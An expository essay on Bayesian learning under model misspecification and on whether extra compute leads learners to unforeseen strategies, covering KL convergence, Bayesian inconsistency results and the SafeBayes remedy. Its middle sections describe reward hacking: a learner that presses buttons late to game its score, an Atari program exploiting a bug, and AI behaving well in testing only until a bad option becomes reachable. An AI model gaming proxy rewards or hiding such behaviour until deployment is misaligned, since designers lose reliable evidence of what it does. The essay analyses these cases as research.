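# Does more compute push a misspecified learner toward strategies outside its hypothesis class?

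## What the question asks: hypothesis classes, misspecification and compute

In statistics and machine learning, a learner is a procedure that turns data into predictions or actions. Its hypothesis class is the set of descriptions of the world that it can represent. A learner is misspecified when that set does not include the true process behind its data. Most learners used in practice are misspecified, from a straight line fitted to a scatter of points to a large language model. Compute is the calculation that goes into a learner. Developers of AI systems keep increasing it, and their systems sometimes find strategies the developers had not thought of. The question is whether extra compute pushes a misspecified learner toward such strategies, and in what sense they could lie outside its hypothesis class.

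### Bayes' rule and the missing truth

Take a lamp that flashes red or green once a second, and a learner that has to guess the next colour. It can entertain two hypotheses. Under "mostly red", every flash is red with probability 0.8, whatever came before. Under "mostly green", the probability of red is 0.2. Before the first flash the learner gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, and these starting probabilities are its prior. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, the probabilities that the learner holds after seeing data:

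$$P(h \mid \text{data}) = \frac{P(h)\,P(\text{data} \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(\text{data} \mid h')}$$

The likelihood, P(data | h), is the probability of the data if h were true. After one red flash, the posterior for "mostly red" is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, and after a second it is about 0.94. To forecast the next flash, the learner averages its hypotheses' predictions, weighting each by that hypothesis's posterior. After one red flash, it assigns red a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

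Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, works through the same example with a general probability in place of 0.8. If one of the two hypotheses is true, the learner almost surely becomes certain of it in the long run.

But suppose the lamp repeats red, red, green forever. Then neither hypothesis is true, and the learner is misspecified. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) defines a statistical model as a family of probability distributions p(·; θ), one for each value of a parameter θ. The model is correctly specified if some value θ* generates the data, and misspecified if no value does. Writers on AI agents tend to call the correctly specified case realizable. *Embedded World-Models* (2018), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also uses the term "grain of truth" to mean that the true environment has nonzero probability in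 the prior. A hypothesis with a prior of exactly zero counts here as missing from the class, since the learner can do nothing with it.

More data does not fix misspecification. Jewson writes that the influence of a badly chosen prior fades as the sample grows, whereas the effect of a misspecified model generally stays. *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) describes the truth as a point outside the hypothesis space, which a learner confined to that space will not reach even with infinite data.

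This vocabulary fits a neural network more loosely, because a network has no explicit list of hypotheses and usually no explicit prior. Its hypothesis class is the set of functions it can compute under some setting of its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Training picks one setting, whereas a Bayesian learner would keep a probability distribution over all of them.

### Why the literal answer is trivial

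If the question is read literally, the answer is no. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, so a hypothesis with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability. Extra compute can make calculating the posterior faster or more precise, but it doesn't change the posterior itself. Similarly, if no setting of a network's weights computes a given function, no amount of training will find one that does. If the developers use the compute for a bigger network that can express the function, they have changed the hypothesis class to include it.

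So a learner never uses a strategy it cannot represent. Anyone who worries about compute and misspecification must mean something else, and there are at least three possibilities.

### Leaving the designers' model

One is that the learner finds a strategy its designers had not considered. A strategy (technically, a policy) is a rule for choosing actions. The designers' model is the set of regularities and strategies considered by the people who built the system and its objective.

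In this example, the lamp learner has two coloured buttons and gets a point for every flash whose colour matches its press. The designers assume that it will press before the flash, but the circuit reads the buttons half a second after the lamp lights up. A learner that waits and then presses the colour already showing gets every point. Late pressing was among its available actions from the start, but the designers overlooked it.

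Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, writes this down with two sets of strategies. The programmer considers a set Π_N, and the AI searches a set Π_M. Let U be the objective that the programmer wrote and V what the programmer actually values. Then trouble arises when

$$\underset{\pi \in \Pi_N}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] = \pi_1, \qquad \underset{\pi \in \Pi_M}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] = \pi_0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_0] \ll \mathbb{E}[V \mid \pi_1]$$

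The best strategy the programmer thought of, π₁, is a good one, but the best strategy the AI can find, π₀, is worth far less to the programmer. Arbital's example comes from a 2009 talk in which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gain in compressing sensory data, which he expected to lead to science and art. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, replied from the audience that an AI could do better by building devices that encrypt monotonous streams of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. The data look random until the key arrives, and then they can be compressed enormously.

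On this reading, the answer depends on the designers as much as on the learner, because a more imaginative team would see fewer surprises from the same system. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that an AI could be less competent than a person overall and still be unpredictable, because it searches a part of the space that people handle badly. The number of surprises is therefore a poor measure of capability by itself.

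### Leaving the part of the class it could reach before

The second possibility concerns which hypotheses a learner can find, rather than which it can represent. If we replace the two lamp hypotheses with all repeating colour patterns up to twenty flashes long, each giving its predicted colour a probability of 0.9, there are about 2.1 million hypotheses. A learner with time to check only six can cover the patterns of length one and two. The best of these is "always red", which is right two times in three. With time to check fourteen, the learner can also cover length three, so it finds red-red-green and guesses every flash correctly.

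The hypothesis class stayed the same throughout. Strictly speaking, the learner is still misspecified, because the lamp never deviates from its cycle and every hypothesis allows for a deviation one time in ten. The effective hypothesis class did grow. This is the part of the class that the learner can find and use with a given budget of data, training and running time.

Machine-learning researchers have several versions of this idea. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, separate representational capacity, everything that a network can express, from effective capacity, everything that a particular training procedure can reach on at least one dataset:

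$$EC(\mathcal{A}) = \bigcup_{\mathcal{D}} \mathcal{A}(\mathcal{D})$$

Here 𝒜(𝒟) is the set of hypotheses that the procedure 𝒜 can reach on the dataset 𝒟, and the union pools these sets over all possible datasets. 𝒜 covers the whole training procedure, including the architecture, the optimiser and the number of passes through the data, so a longer training run is formally a different 𝒜. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) makes the compute budget explicit by defining the set of solutions that gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights step by step) can reach within a budget t. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) argues that including every reachable hypothesis is too broad, because it ignores how likely training is to produce each one, and keeps only those with a likelihood of at least some threshold ε.

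That last refinement matters in practice because a strategy that training finds once in a million runs is reachable by Arpit and colleagues' definition, yet developers are unlikely ever to see it. If more compute raises the rate to one run in three, whether the learner has acquired a new strategy or become more likely to use an old one depends on ε. Disputes about "new" abilities often seem to be about where to set that threshold.

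This kind of change can also make testing misleading. In Arbital's notation, the options open to an AI during development form a set Π_L, smaller than Π_M, and the bad option π₀ may lie outside it. The designers then see the system behave well for as long as it cannot reach π₀. Arbital's *Context disaster* uses its title as the name for cases where good behaviour in development fails to carry over once the AI becomes smarter. Testing would likewise miss late pressing if the learner's first version were too slow to see a flash and press within half a second.

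### Predicting what no single hypothesis predicts

The third possibility is that the learner's forecast matches none of its hypotheses. After one red flash, the original two-hypothesis learner expected red with probability 0.68, a weighted average of the 0.8 and 0.2 that its hypotheses imply. Such an average can be closer to the truth than either hypothesis. Red comes up two times in three, and a learner that kept a weight of 7/9 on "mostly red" would forecast exactly that frequency.

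The freedom has limits. A weighted average of 0.2 and 0.8 always lies between them, so this learner can never be sure of the next colour, as the red-red-green cycle would justify. Bayes' rule does not hold the weights at 7/9 either. Each full cycle multiplies the odds on "mostly red" by four, and the learner drifts toward its closest hypothesis, the member of the class with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. (KL divergence is the average loss in log probability from predicting with one distribution when another is true; statisticians call the closest hypothesis pseudo-true.)

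In QuantEcon's *Incorrect Models*, a lecture in an online economics course, nature draws wages from one of two distributions, f and g, and flips a weighted coin every period to decide which. One learner thinks that nature chose between f and g once, at the beginning. This learner is misspecified, because the wages really come from a blend of the two that is neither f nor g. Another learner knows that nature chooses again each period and only has to estimate the weight of the coin, so its hypothesis class includes the blend. The same forecast can therefore be outside one learner's hypothesis class and inside another's, which makes averaging the mildest of the three senses in which a learner can go beyond its hypotheses.

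### Strategies with no hypothesis behind them

Late pressing is puzzling if learners reason from beliefs to actions. The lamp learner's hypotheses are all about colours, so how could it exploit a circuit it has no hypothesis about?

The learner can find the late-press strategy by trial and error. Suppose it varies the timing and colour of its presses at random and keeps only the changes that raise its score. Early presses earn at most about two points in three. Some late presses that match the visible colour earn more, so the learner keeps them and further variations on them. After enough rounds it presses late every time. This process doesn't require a description of the circuit, true or false, only that the circuit affect the score.

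Real systems work this way. MIT Technology Review's *AI can beat us at games—but sometimes, that's by cheating* describes a program that gradually mutated its way of playing Atari games and kept the tricks that worked, one of which exploited a software bug. In reinforcement learning, a more refined form of trial and error behind much of modern AI, an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward by attempting a task repeatedly.

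So misspecification constrains a learner's explicit beliefs much more tightly than its strategies. The learner must still be able to carry out a strategy (a learner with no control over its timing would never press late), but it doesn't have to represent why the strategy works. This may hold only for fairly narrow tricks. *General agents need world models* argues that agents capable across a broad class of goals do need a model of their environment, assuming that the environment is finite, its rules do not change, and every state is reachable from every other.

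### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

Trial and error rewards whatever scores well, so the choice of score matters. The designers of the lamp game wanted forecasts, but they counted matching presses. That count is a proxy reward, a measurable score that stands in for what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual proxies for language models. They include a second model's prediction of which of two answers people would prefer, a verdict from another AI acting as judge, and the result of an automatic checker that runs tests on code or checks a final answer in mathematics.

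Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy by a route that the designers did not intend. Definitions differ in how much damage they require. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) uses the term for cases where optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) requires only that a system improve the measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. Late pressing qualifies under both definitions, since the score reaches its maximum and the forecasting stops.

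Reward hacking and departures from the designers' model overlap, but each can occur without the other. In 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that broke with Go convention and helped it win the game. Nobody had anticipated the move, but it was just what the designers wanted. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect this story alongside accounts of systems that gamed their rewards, and argue that the same optimisation process drives both. A reward hack, conversely, can be unintended but foreseen, as when a team trains on tests it knows are easy to cheat.

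Reward misspecification is easily confused with misspecification of the learner. Wang and colleagues use the first term when the proxy fails to rank outcomes as the true objective would. That is a flaw in the objective, whereas a misspecified learner has a flaw in its beliefs. Even a learner with a perfectly accurate model of the lamp, the buttons and the circuit would have good reason to press late.

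### Ways of spending compute

"More compute" covers several different purchases.

- Model size. More parameters enlarge the class itself, as more memory would let the lamp learner store patterns of forty flashes.
- Training data and steps. These leave the class alone. More steps take the optimiser to settings it would not otherwise have reached, and more data change which hypothesis fits best. For a language model the bulk of this is pretraining, in which it learns to predict text, and the result is called a base model.
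- Reinforcement learning, which for language models usually comes after pretraining. It pays for attempts at tasks and strengthens whatever the proxy reward favours, including any flaw in the proxy that an attempt happens to hit.
- Running time. The weights stay fixed while the system reasons for longer or makes more attempts at the problem in front of it. Forethought, a research organisation, uses the term "compute extrapolation" for methods that keep turning extra running time into better performance at amounts that never occurred in training. Designers who rely on what they saw in training have then never seen the system at full stretch.

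We have no reason to expect these uses of compute to have the same effect. Arpit and colleagues point out that adding units to a network and training it for longer both raise its effective capacity, but only the added units change what it can represent. Training a system to predict text more accurately need not make it more likely to pursue a flawed score, while a modest amount of reinforcement learning on that score might. Extra running time could help a system find a loophole, or an honest solution that makes the loophole unnecessary. A new generation of AI models typically differs from the last in all of these respects at once, so if it exploits flawed scores more, comparing the two generations doesn't show which change was responsible. Identifying the cause requires experiments that vary one resource at a time.

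## Predicting what a learner believes when none of its hypotheses is true

A Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false usually becomes as confident in one of them as a learner that has found the truth. Anyone who knows the true process can predict which one, using little more than Bayes' rule and an average. There are exceptions, some of them in ordinary statistical problems, and in those cases a larger hypothesis class can leave the learner worse off.

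### Why the posterior moves to the closest hypothesis

Take two hypotheses, A and B, that give an observation x the probabilities p_A(x) and p_B(x). If we write Bayes' rule once for each and divide, the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms turns products into sums:

$$\ln\frac{P(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(B\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}=\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{p_A(x_i)}{p_B(x_i)}$$

The left side is the log odds of A against B. The prior adds a constant, and each observation adds a term that is positive if A gave that observation a higher probability than B did.

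Now let the observations be independent draws from a true distribution q, which may be neither A nor B. By the law of large numbers, the average term approaches its expected value under q. Writing D(q‖p) for the KL divergence, the expected value of ln(q/p) under q, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\ln\frac{p_A(x)}{p_B(x)}\right]=D(q\,\|\,p_B)-D(q\,\|\,p_A)$$

So after n observations the log odds on A are roughly n times the difference between the two divergences. If A is closer to the truth, the odds on A grow exponentially. The learner doesn't need q to compute the odds, because q cancels out of the ratio.

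The classic source for the general result is Berk (1966), *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Liang states it for a finite class of hypotheses, where the posterior probability of the set of closest hypotheses tends to 1 with probability one. This set includes only hypotheses with positive prior probability. The draws must also come from one fixed distribution, which rules out data that depend on the learner's own actions.

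### A coin that neither hypothesis describes

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and the learner entertains only the values 0.5 and 0.9. The two divergences, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), are

$$D(0.6\,\|\,0.5)=0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.5}+0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.5}\approx 0.020$$

$$D(0.6\,\|\,0.9)=0.6\ln\tfrac{0.6}{0.9}+0.4\ln\tfrac{0.4}{0.1}\approx 0.311$$

The log odds on 0.5 therefore grow by about 0.29 per flip on average. A head lowers them by 0.59, because heads are more likely under 0.9, and a tail raises them by 1.61. Six heads and four tails together raise them by about 2.9, which turns even odds into 18 to 1. After fifty flips in the same proportion, the odds are about two million to one, and the learner is practically certain of the false hypothesis that the coin is fair.

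An unlucky run of flips can point the other way for a while. *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* gives an approximation for how often that happens. With n observations, a difference ΔK between the divergences and a standard deviation σ for the single terms of the sum, *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification* puts the chance that the worse hypothesis leads by a factor of k or more at

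$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt n}{\sigma}\left[\frac{\ln k}{n}+|\Delta K|\right]\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For this coin σ is about 1.08. Setting k to 1, so that any lead counts, gives 20% after ten flips and 0.3% after a hundred.

The speed of convergence depends on the gap between the hypotheses' divergences from the truth, not on how wrong the better one is. In Liang's example the true probability is 2/3 and the hypotheses are 4/5 and 1/2, with divergences of 0.049 and 0.057 nats. (Liang prints them in base-10 logarithms, as 0.021 and 0.025.) The learner will end up certain of 4/5, but the log odds grow by an average of only 0.008 per observation. It needs about 370 observations to reach the 18 to 1 odds that the first coin produces in ten. The approximation above gives the worse hypothesis a 45% chance of being ahead after 100 observations and an 11% chance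 after 10,000. Predicting a real learner's beliefs at a particular moment therefore requires the gap and the sample size as well as the limit, which the learner may not reach for a long time.

### Confidence that carries no information about fit

A learner can't tell from the odds between its two hypotheses that both are poor. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* shows this with an extreme case. Under one hypothesis, the probability of success is exactly some value θ₀. Under the other, it is below θ₀, with every such value equally likely. If the data are n successes in a row, the Bayes factor (the ratio by which data change the odds between two hypotheses) is n + 1 in favour of θ₀, whatever θ₀ is. So 100 straight successes favour "this coin is fair" over "this coin is biased toward failure" by 101 to 1, although the data clearly rule out both.

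A standard textbook model has the same property in a less obvious form. In *The Bayesian Way*, Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) describe a learner that estimates the mean of some measurements and assumes that they vary around it with a variance of 1. If its prior for the mean has variance τ², its posterior after n measurements has variance 1/(1/τ² + n), which depends on the number of measurements but not their values. If the measurements actually have a standard deviation of 10, then after 100 of them the learner's posterior standard deviation is about 0.1, while the typical error of its estimate is about 1.

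A high posterior probability therefore doesn't show that the learner is well specified. To check, someone has to compare the learner's forecasts with the data directly, or with the forecasts of a hypothesis outside the class.

### When two hypotheses are equally close

Suppose the coin is fair and the two hypotheses are that it lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8. By symmetry, both have the same divergence from the truth, about 0.223 nats, so the log odds between them do not change on average. Each head raises the log odds on 0.8 by ln 4, or about 1.39, and each tail lowers them by the same amount. If the odds start even, the odds on 0.8 are 4^(heads − tails).

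That number follows a random walk. Its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of flips, to about 8 after 100 flips and 80 after 10,000. A lead of 8 heads already means odds of 65,536 to 1. The walk also returns to zero infinitely often, with ever longer waits in between. So the learner will spend long stretches almost certain that the coin favours heads, then become just as certain that it favours tails, and keep switching forever. Berk warned in 1966 that the posterior settles on the set of closest hypotheses but need not converge in any sense within that set.

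Exact ties happen only by coincidence, but Liang's near-tie behaves much like an exact tie for the first few thousand observations. Someone who watched that learner for a while could easily mistake the swings in its beliefs for a response to a change in the world.

### Forecasts outside the class

When the learner in the tied case puts equal weight on 0.2 and 0.8, it predicts heads with probability 0.5, which is exactly right even though neither hypothesis implies it. Its expected log loss is then 0.693 nats per flip, the lowest any forecaster can achieve on a fair coin. Either hypothesis alone would have an expected loss of 0.916 nats per flip.

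The forecast rarely stays at 0.5. A fair coin gives equal numbers of heads and tails after 100 flips only about 8% of the time, and after 10,000 flips less than 1% of the time. A lead of two heads makes the odds 16 to 1 in favor of the 0.8 hypothesis and moves the forecast to 0.765.

The same thing happens with the 0.6 coin, where there is no tie. Giving 0.5 three times the weight of 0.9 yields a forecast of exactly 0.6. A learner that starts from even odds reaches that weighting after about four typical flips, then keeps shifting weight toward 0.5. The table tracks this learner over sequences with heads and tails in their true proportion. The last column is the KL divergence of the truth from the forecast, which is the expected loss on the next flip beyond the unavoidable minimum.

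| Flips so far | Odds on 0.5 against 0.9 | Forecast of heads | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.700 | 0.023 |
| 5 (3 heads) | 4.3 | 0.576 | 0.001 |
| 10 (6 heads) | 18 | 0.521 | 0.013 |
| 20 (12 heads) | 338 | 0.501 | 0.020 |

The forecast is best after about five flips and then gets worse as more evidence comes in. A learner whose prior happened to be three to one would forecast perfectly before the first flip and then get steadily worse on average.

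Like the misspecified learner in QuantEcon's wage example, this learner assumes that a single hypothesis governs the whole sequence. It therefore lowers the 0.9 coin's weight when it sees evidence that the coin doesn't govern the whole sequence, even though a small weight on that coin was improving its forecasts.

What the learner does have is a guarantee about its total loss. Let h* be any hypothesis in the class. A sum of positive numbers is at least as large as any one of them, so

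$$-\ln\sum_h P(h)\,p_h(\text{data})\;\le\;-\ln p_{h^*}(\text{data})-\ln P(h^*)$$

The left side is the total log loss of a learner that always forecasts with the weighted average of its hypotheses' predictions. This loss can exceed the best hypothesis's total by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior. With two hypotheses of equal prior probability, the limit is 0.69 nats over the whole sequence, however long it is. The inequality allows the learner to do better than all of its hypotheses but does not guarantee that it will.

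### What larger classes require

The argument from the law of large numbers works for finitely many hypotheses because the evidence favoring the closest one over each alternative grows at a steady rate specific to that alternative. With infinitely many alternatives, some may fit the data better by chance at any given time. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) gives conditions under which the posterior still concentrates around the closest hypothesis. One condition is that at least one hypothesis has a finite divergence from the truth, which rules out a class where every hypothesis gives zero probability to something that happens. The other conditions concern the prior and the size of the class.

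Let ε_n be a distance that shrinks to zero as n grows, but slowly enough that nε_n² goes to infinity. The posterior probability of all hypotheses further than a constant times ε_n from the closest one tends to zero if three conditions hold. First, the prior puts at least e^(−Lnε_n²) of its probability, for some constant L, on hypotheses whose divergence is within about ε_n² of the minimum. Second, for every distance ε greater than ε_n, the hypotheses between ε and 2ε from the closest one can be covered by at most e^(nε_n²) convex sets, each clearly distinguishable from the closest hypothesis. A set of distributions is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. The third is a technical condition on likelihood ratios.

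Why convex sets? Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2015), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, simplify the proof in a way that makes the reason visible. The posterior probability of any set A of hypotheses is proportional to

$$\Pi(A)\times\frac{\hat f_A(\text{data})}{f^*(\text{data})}$$

where Π(A) is the prior probability of the set, f* is the closest hypothesis, and f̂_A is the average of the members of A, weighted by the prior. So a set keeps or loses its posterior probability according to how well its average predicts. Every member of A could be far from the truth and the set could still hold on to its weight, if the members' errors cancelled. Ramamoorthi and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when A is convex and all its members are further from the truth than f* by some fixed margin, since the averages are then members too and have to be worse as well. A finite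 class is safe because it splits into single hypotheses, and a set of one is convex.

They also give examples in which the prior puts plenty of probability near the closest hypothesis but the posterior still fails to concentrate there, so the condition on the size of the class cannot simply be dropped.

Many kinds of misspecification do not harm the estimate of the quantity the user cares about. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a learner fitting a curve can find the right one even if it wrongly assumes that the noise is normally distributed.

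### A class with endless lucky guessers

Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, prove that the convergence can fail completely. Their learner must label examples 0 or 1 using an infinite list of classifiers. The first classifier is the best, with an error rate of, say, 20%. The others are right on every easy example, but on hard examples each is right only half the time, independently of the others. If 60% of examples are hard, each of these classifiers has an error rate of 30%.

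Bayes' rule requires probabilities, but a classifier outputs only labels. The learner therefore makes the common assumption that each classifier errs at some constant rate across all examples. This makes the model misspecified, because the bad classifiers make all their errors on the hard examples. The hypothesis closest to the truth is still the good classifier combined with its true error rate.

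When the learner has seen 1,000 examples, about 600 of them are hard. A given bad classifier gets all 600 right with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰, so among roughly the first 2⁶⁰⁰ on the list there will be one that did. The prior falls off roughly as one over a classifier's position in the list, so this lucky classifier has a penalty of about 600 bits for being so far down. It has almost no other penalty, because it has made no errors. The good classifier has made about 200 errors, which add about 722 bits to its penalty under the constant-rate assumption. The learner therefore favors the lucky classifier by more than 100 bits, which means odds of more than 2¹⁰⁰ to 1.

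On the next thousand examples, that classifier will err 30% of the time and lose its lead. By then another classifier, much further down the list, will have done well on all 2,000 examples by chance, and it will take over. The learner keeps switching like this forever. Averaging over the posterior does not help, because nearly all the weight is on classifiers that have done well only by chance.

If the best classifier has error rate μ, Grünwald and Langford can build a problem in which the learner's error rate stays at any chosen value below H(μ)/2, where H(μ) is the entropy in bits of a coin with bias μ. The gap between the two error rates is largest at μ = 0.2, where the learner's can be almost 0.36. They also prove that the Bayesian learner's error rate, averaged over the sequence, cannot stay above H(μ), which is about 8% when the best classifier errs 1% of the time.

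Raising the good classifier's prior, even to just below 1, does not fix this. If the good classifier with a constant error rate were the true process, any positive prior would be enough for the posterior to concentrate on it. The theorems on misspecified learners do not apply because they assume the class is either simple, such as a finite number of classifiers, or convex, and this class is neither. Adding all the averages would make the class convex and restore convergence, but possibly to a distribution that classifies worse than the good classifier, since the distribution with the smallest KL divergence may no longer have the lowest error rate.

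Keeping the class and the prior and changing the rule does work. Grünwald and Langford's alternative picks the classifier that minimises its observed error rate plus a penalty,

$$\hat e(c)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(c)}+\ln m}{2m}}$$

where m is the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, the lucky classifier scores about 0.46 and the good one about 0.26 if its prior is one half. So everything that the learner needed was available to it, and the failure came from what Bayes' rule did with a false assumption about noise.

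The construction is artificial. By the paper's own account, statisticians mostly apply this conversion to classifiers with real-valued outputs, but the classifiers here output only 0 or 1. The construction also relies on a slowly decaying prior. With a faster polynomial decay, the good classifier has to be better for the argument to work, and the possible gap shrinks.

### The same failure in linear regression

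Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, looked for the problem in a method statisticians routinely use. Their learner predicts a number from up to 50 inputs by averaging over models that use the first p inputs, for every p from 0 to 50. All its hypotheses assume that the noise has the same variance everywhere.

The true response is 0.1 times the sum of the first four inputs, plus noise. In one set of runs, the noise variance was always 1/40, so the class contained the truth, and the learner did very well. In the other, a coin toss decided whether each data point had all inputs and the response equal to zero, with no noise, or followed the same rule with a noise variance of 1/20. This kept the average variance at 1/40. In both sets, the closest hypothesis has the first four inputs, the right coefficients and a variance of 1/40,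 and no other hypothesis in the class predicts with a smaller squared error.

The noiseless points lie exactly on the correct line, yet with them in the data, the learner put its weight on models with far too many inputs, made predictions with large squared error, and underestimated how large its errors would be. It recovered only at much larger sample sizes. In a simpler version, the true curve was flat and the learner could fit polynomials of degree up to 50. Given 100 points, it fit a visibly wiggly curve.

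In these experiments the learner satisfies the guarantee on total log loss without approaching the closest hypothesis. The overcomplicated models nearly agree where all inputs are zero and disagree elsewhere. Their average is therefore a narrow forecast at zero and a wide one everywhere else, which roughly matches the data. No hypothesis in the class has that shape, because each has constant noise. The average gains so much log probability at zero that it beats the closest hypothesis overall, even though its central prediction elsewhere is poor. Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a forecaster with a lower log loss could encode the data in fewer bits.

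They distinguish benign misspecification, where no average of hypotheses is closer to the truth than the best single one, from bad misspecification, where some average is. The 0.6 coin is an example of bad misspecification, as the three-to-one weighting shows, but with only two hypotheses the posterior still converges. Bad misspecification makes the failure possible, and a rich enough hypothesis class can then cause it.

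If the data really came from a hypothesis drawn from the prior, the average would beat that hypothesis by K nats with probability at most e^(−K). In one run, the average was more than 30 nats ahead of the best hypothesis after about 90 points, which has a probability of less than one in ten trillion under the learner's assumptions. This was a warning that those assumptions were wrong, but ordinary updating does not use it.

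Whether this is a failure depends on what the learner is used for. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) point out in the first version of *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* that standard Bayes is fine for someone who only wants a low log loss. It fails users who want the central prediction, a reliable error estimate, or the right list of inputs.

This evidence comes from simulations with a finite number of inputs, and Grünwald and van Ommen do not prove that the learner would fail forever with infinitely many. They describe their noiseless points as "evilly chosen", but adding a little noise to those points weakens the effect without removing it. One alternative prior protected the learner when half the points were easy, but not when the share was slightly higher. They also cite a preliminary report by Rianne de Heide, who found the same overfitting in data on daily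 maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and air pollution in London. I think the regression result is good evidence that the problem can arise in practice, but very little evidence about how often it does.

### Repair by a smaller learning rate

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to make each observation count for less. They raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

$$P(h\mid\text{data},\eta)\;\propto\;P(h)\,P(\text{data}\mid h)^{\eta}$$

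With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the learner keeps its prior. Each update changes the log odds by η times as much as Bayes' rule would.

Taking smaller steps in the same direction doesn't change the outcome for the two-hypothesis coins. With η = 0.5, the learner facing the 0.6 coin still becomes certain of 0.5, but half as fast, and the tied learner still swings. In larger classes, smaller steps can change the outcome because they reduce the weight of the data relative to the prior. When a complicated hypothesis fits by chance, that fit raises its probability by less than it otherwise would, while its low prior still counts in full.

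There is a more exact account, and the 0.6 coin is enough to show how it works. Take each hypothesis and reweight the true probabilities by how it compares with the closest hypothesis, raised to the power η. Heads has true probability 0.6, so the hypothesis 0.9 becomes

$$0.6\left(\tfrac{0.9}{0.5}\right)^{\eta}\text{ for heads},\qquad 0.4\left(\tfrac{0.1}{0.5}\right)^{\eta}\text{ for tails}$$

After reweighting, the closest hypothesis, 0.5, becomes the true probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4. Ordinary Bayesian updating on the reweighted hypotheses gives the same posterior as updating on the original ones with learning rate η. At η = 1, the reweighted values for the hypothesis 0.9 are 1.08 and 0.08, which add up to more than 1 and so cannot be probabilities. At η = 0.5, they are about 0.80 and 0.18. The small remainder can be assigned to an outcome that never occurs, which makes the learner equivalent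 to a well-specified one. The sum is 1 at about η = 0.58. Below a threshold of this kind, the usual convergence theorems for well-specified learners apply, but convergence is slower by a factor of about 1/η.

The threshold depends on the truth, and *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) stresses that nobody can know it in practice, so every usable method has to choose η from the data. Grünwald and van Ommen use SafeBayes, which tries a grid of η values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order. At each observation, it computes the expected log loss of a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior given the earlier observations. It then picks the η with the smallest total loss.

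The important step is drawing one hypothesis at random instead of forecasting with the average. The average can score well through hypercompression, so choosing η by its score gives values close to 1 and does not fix the problem. A randomly drawn hypothesis scores well only if the posterior has moved toward hypotheses that are good individually.

In the polynomial example with 100 points, SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 and recovered a nearly flat curve. In the main experiment, it quickly found the right number of inputs. It needed about twice as many data points with the misspecified model as with the correct one to reach the same accuracy, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. With a correct model, it did slightly worse than ordinary Bayes.

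The proofs cover less than the experiments do. According to the 2014 paper, the main convergence theorem for SafeBayes requires bounded likelihood ratios and an average over all the posteriors so far, instead of the latest posterior, which a user would normally take. de Heide, Kirichenko and colleagues (2019), in *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression*, extend the theory of learning rates to a wider family of regression models, under a condition on the tails of the true distribution. Grünwald and van Ommen, in the *Supplementary material* to the 2017 paper, acknowledge that some problems with misspecified models cannot be fixed by any choice of learning rate.

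### More data, more exact inference, or a larger class

With the hypothesis class and prior fixed, more data makes the learner in the 0.6 coin example more certain of 0.5, and its forecast stays wrong by 0.1 however long it runs. In the tied case, more data makes the swings wider. It eventually helps in the regression example, after the learner does badly for a long time, but it never helps in the classification example.

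The developer could instead spend compute on more exact inference, but that would not have helped in the regression experiments. Grünwald and van Ommen chose priors for which the posterior has an exact formula, so none of their results come from approximation, and more compute would have reproduced the same wiggly curves. More exact inference brings the learner closer to its posterior. If the posterior is in the wrong place, a cruder method that updates less than Bayes' rule prescribes may forecast better, and reducing the learning rate makes the learner update less on purpose.

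A learner can also use extra compute to consider more hypotheses. In the classification example, finding the exact posterior from m examples would require considering every classifier with a prior above 2⁻ᵐ, which no real computer could do. A learner that can check only the first million has a finite effective hypothesis class, so the convergence theorem applies and the learner settles on the good classifier given enough data. If the number it could check grew exponentially with the number of examples, it could again consider classifiers that fit the data by luck. The effect is milder in the regression example. When Grünwald and van Ommen raised the maximum number of inputs from 50 to 100, the well-specified learner was unaffected, but the misspecified learner took much longer to recover, even though the closest hypothesis was the same.

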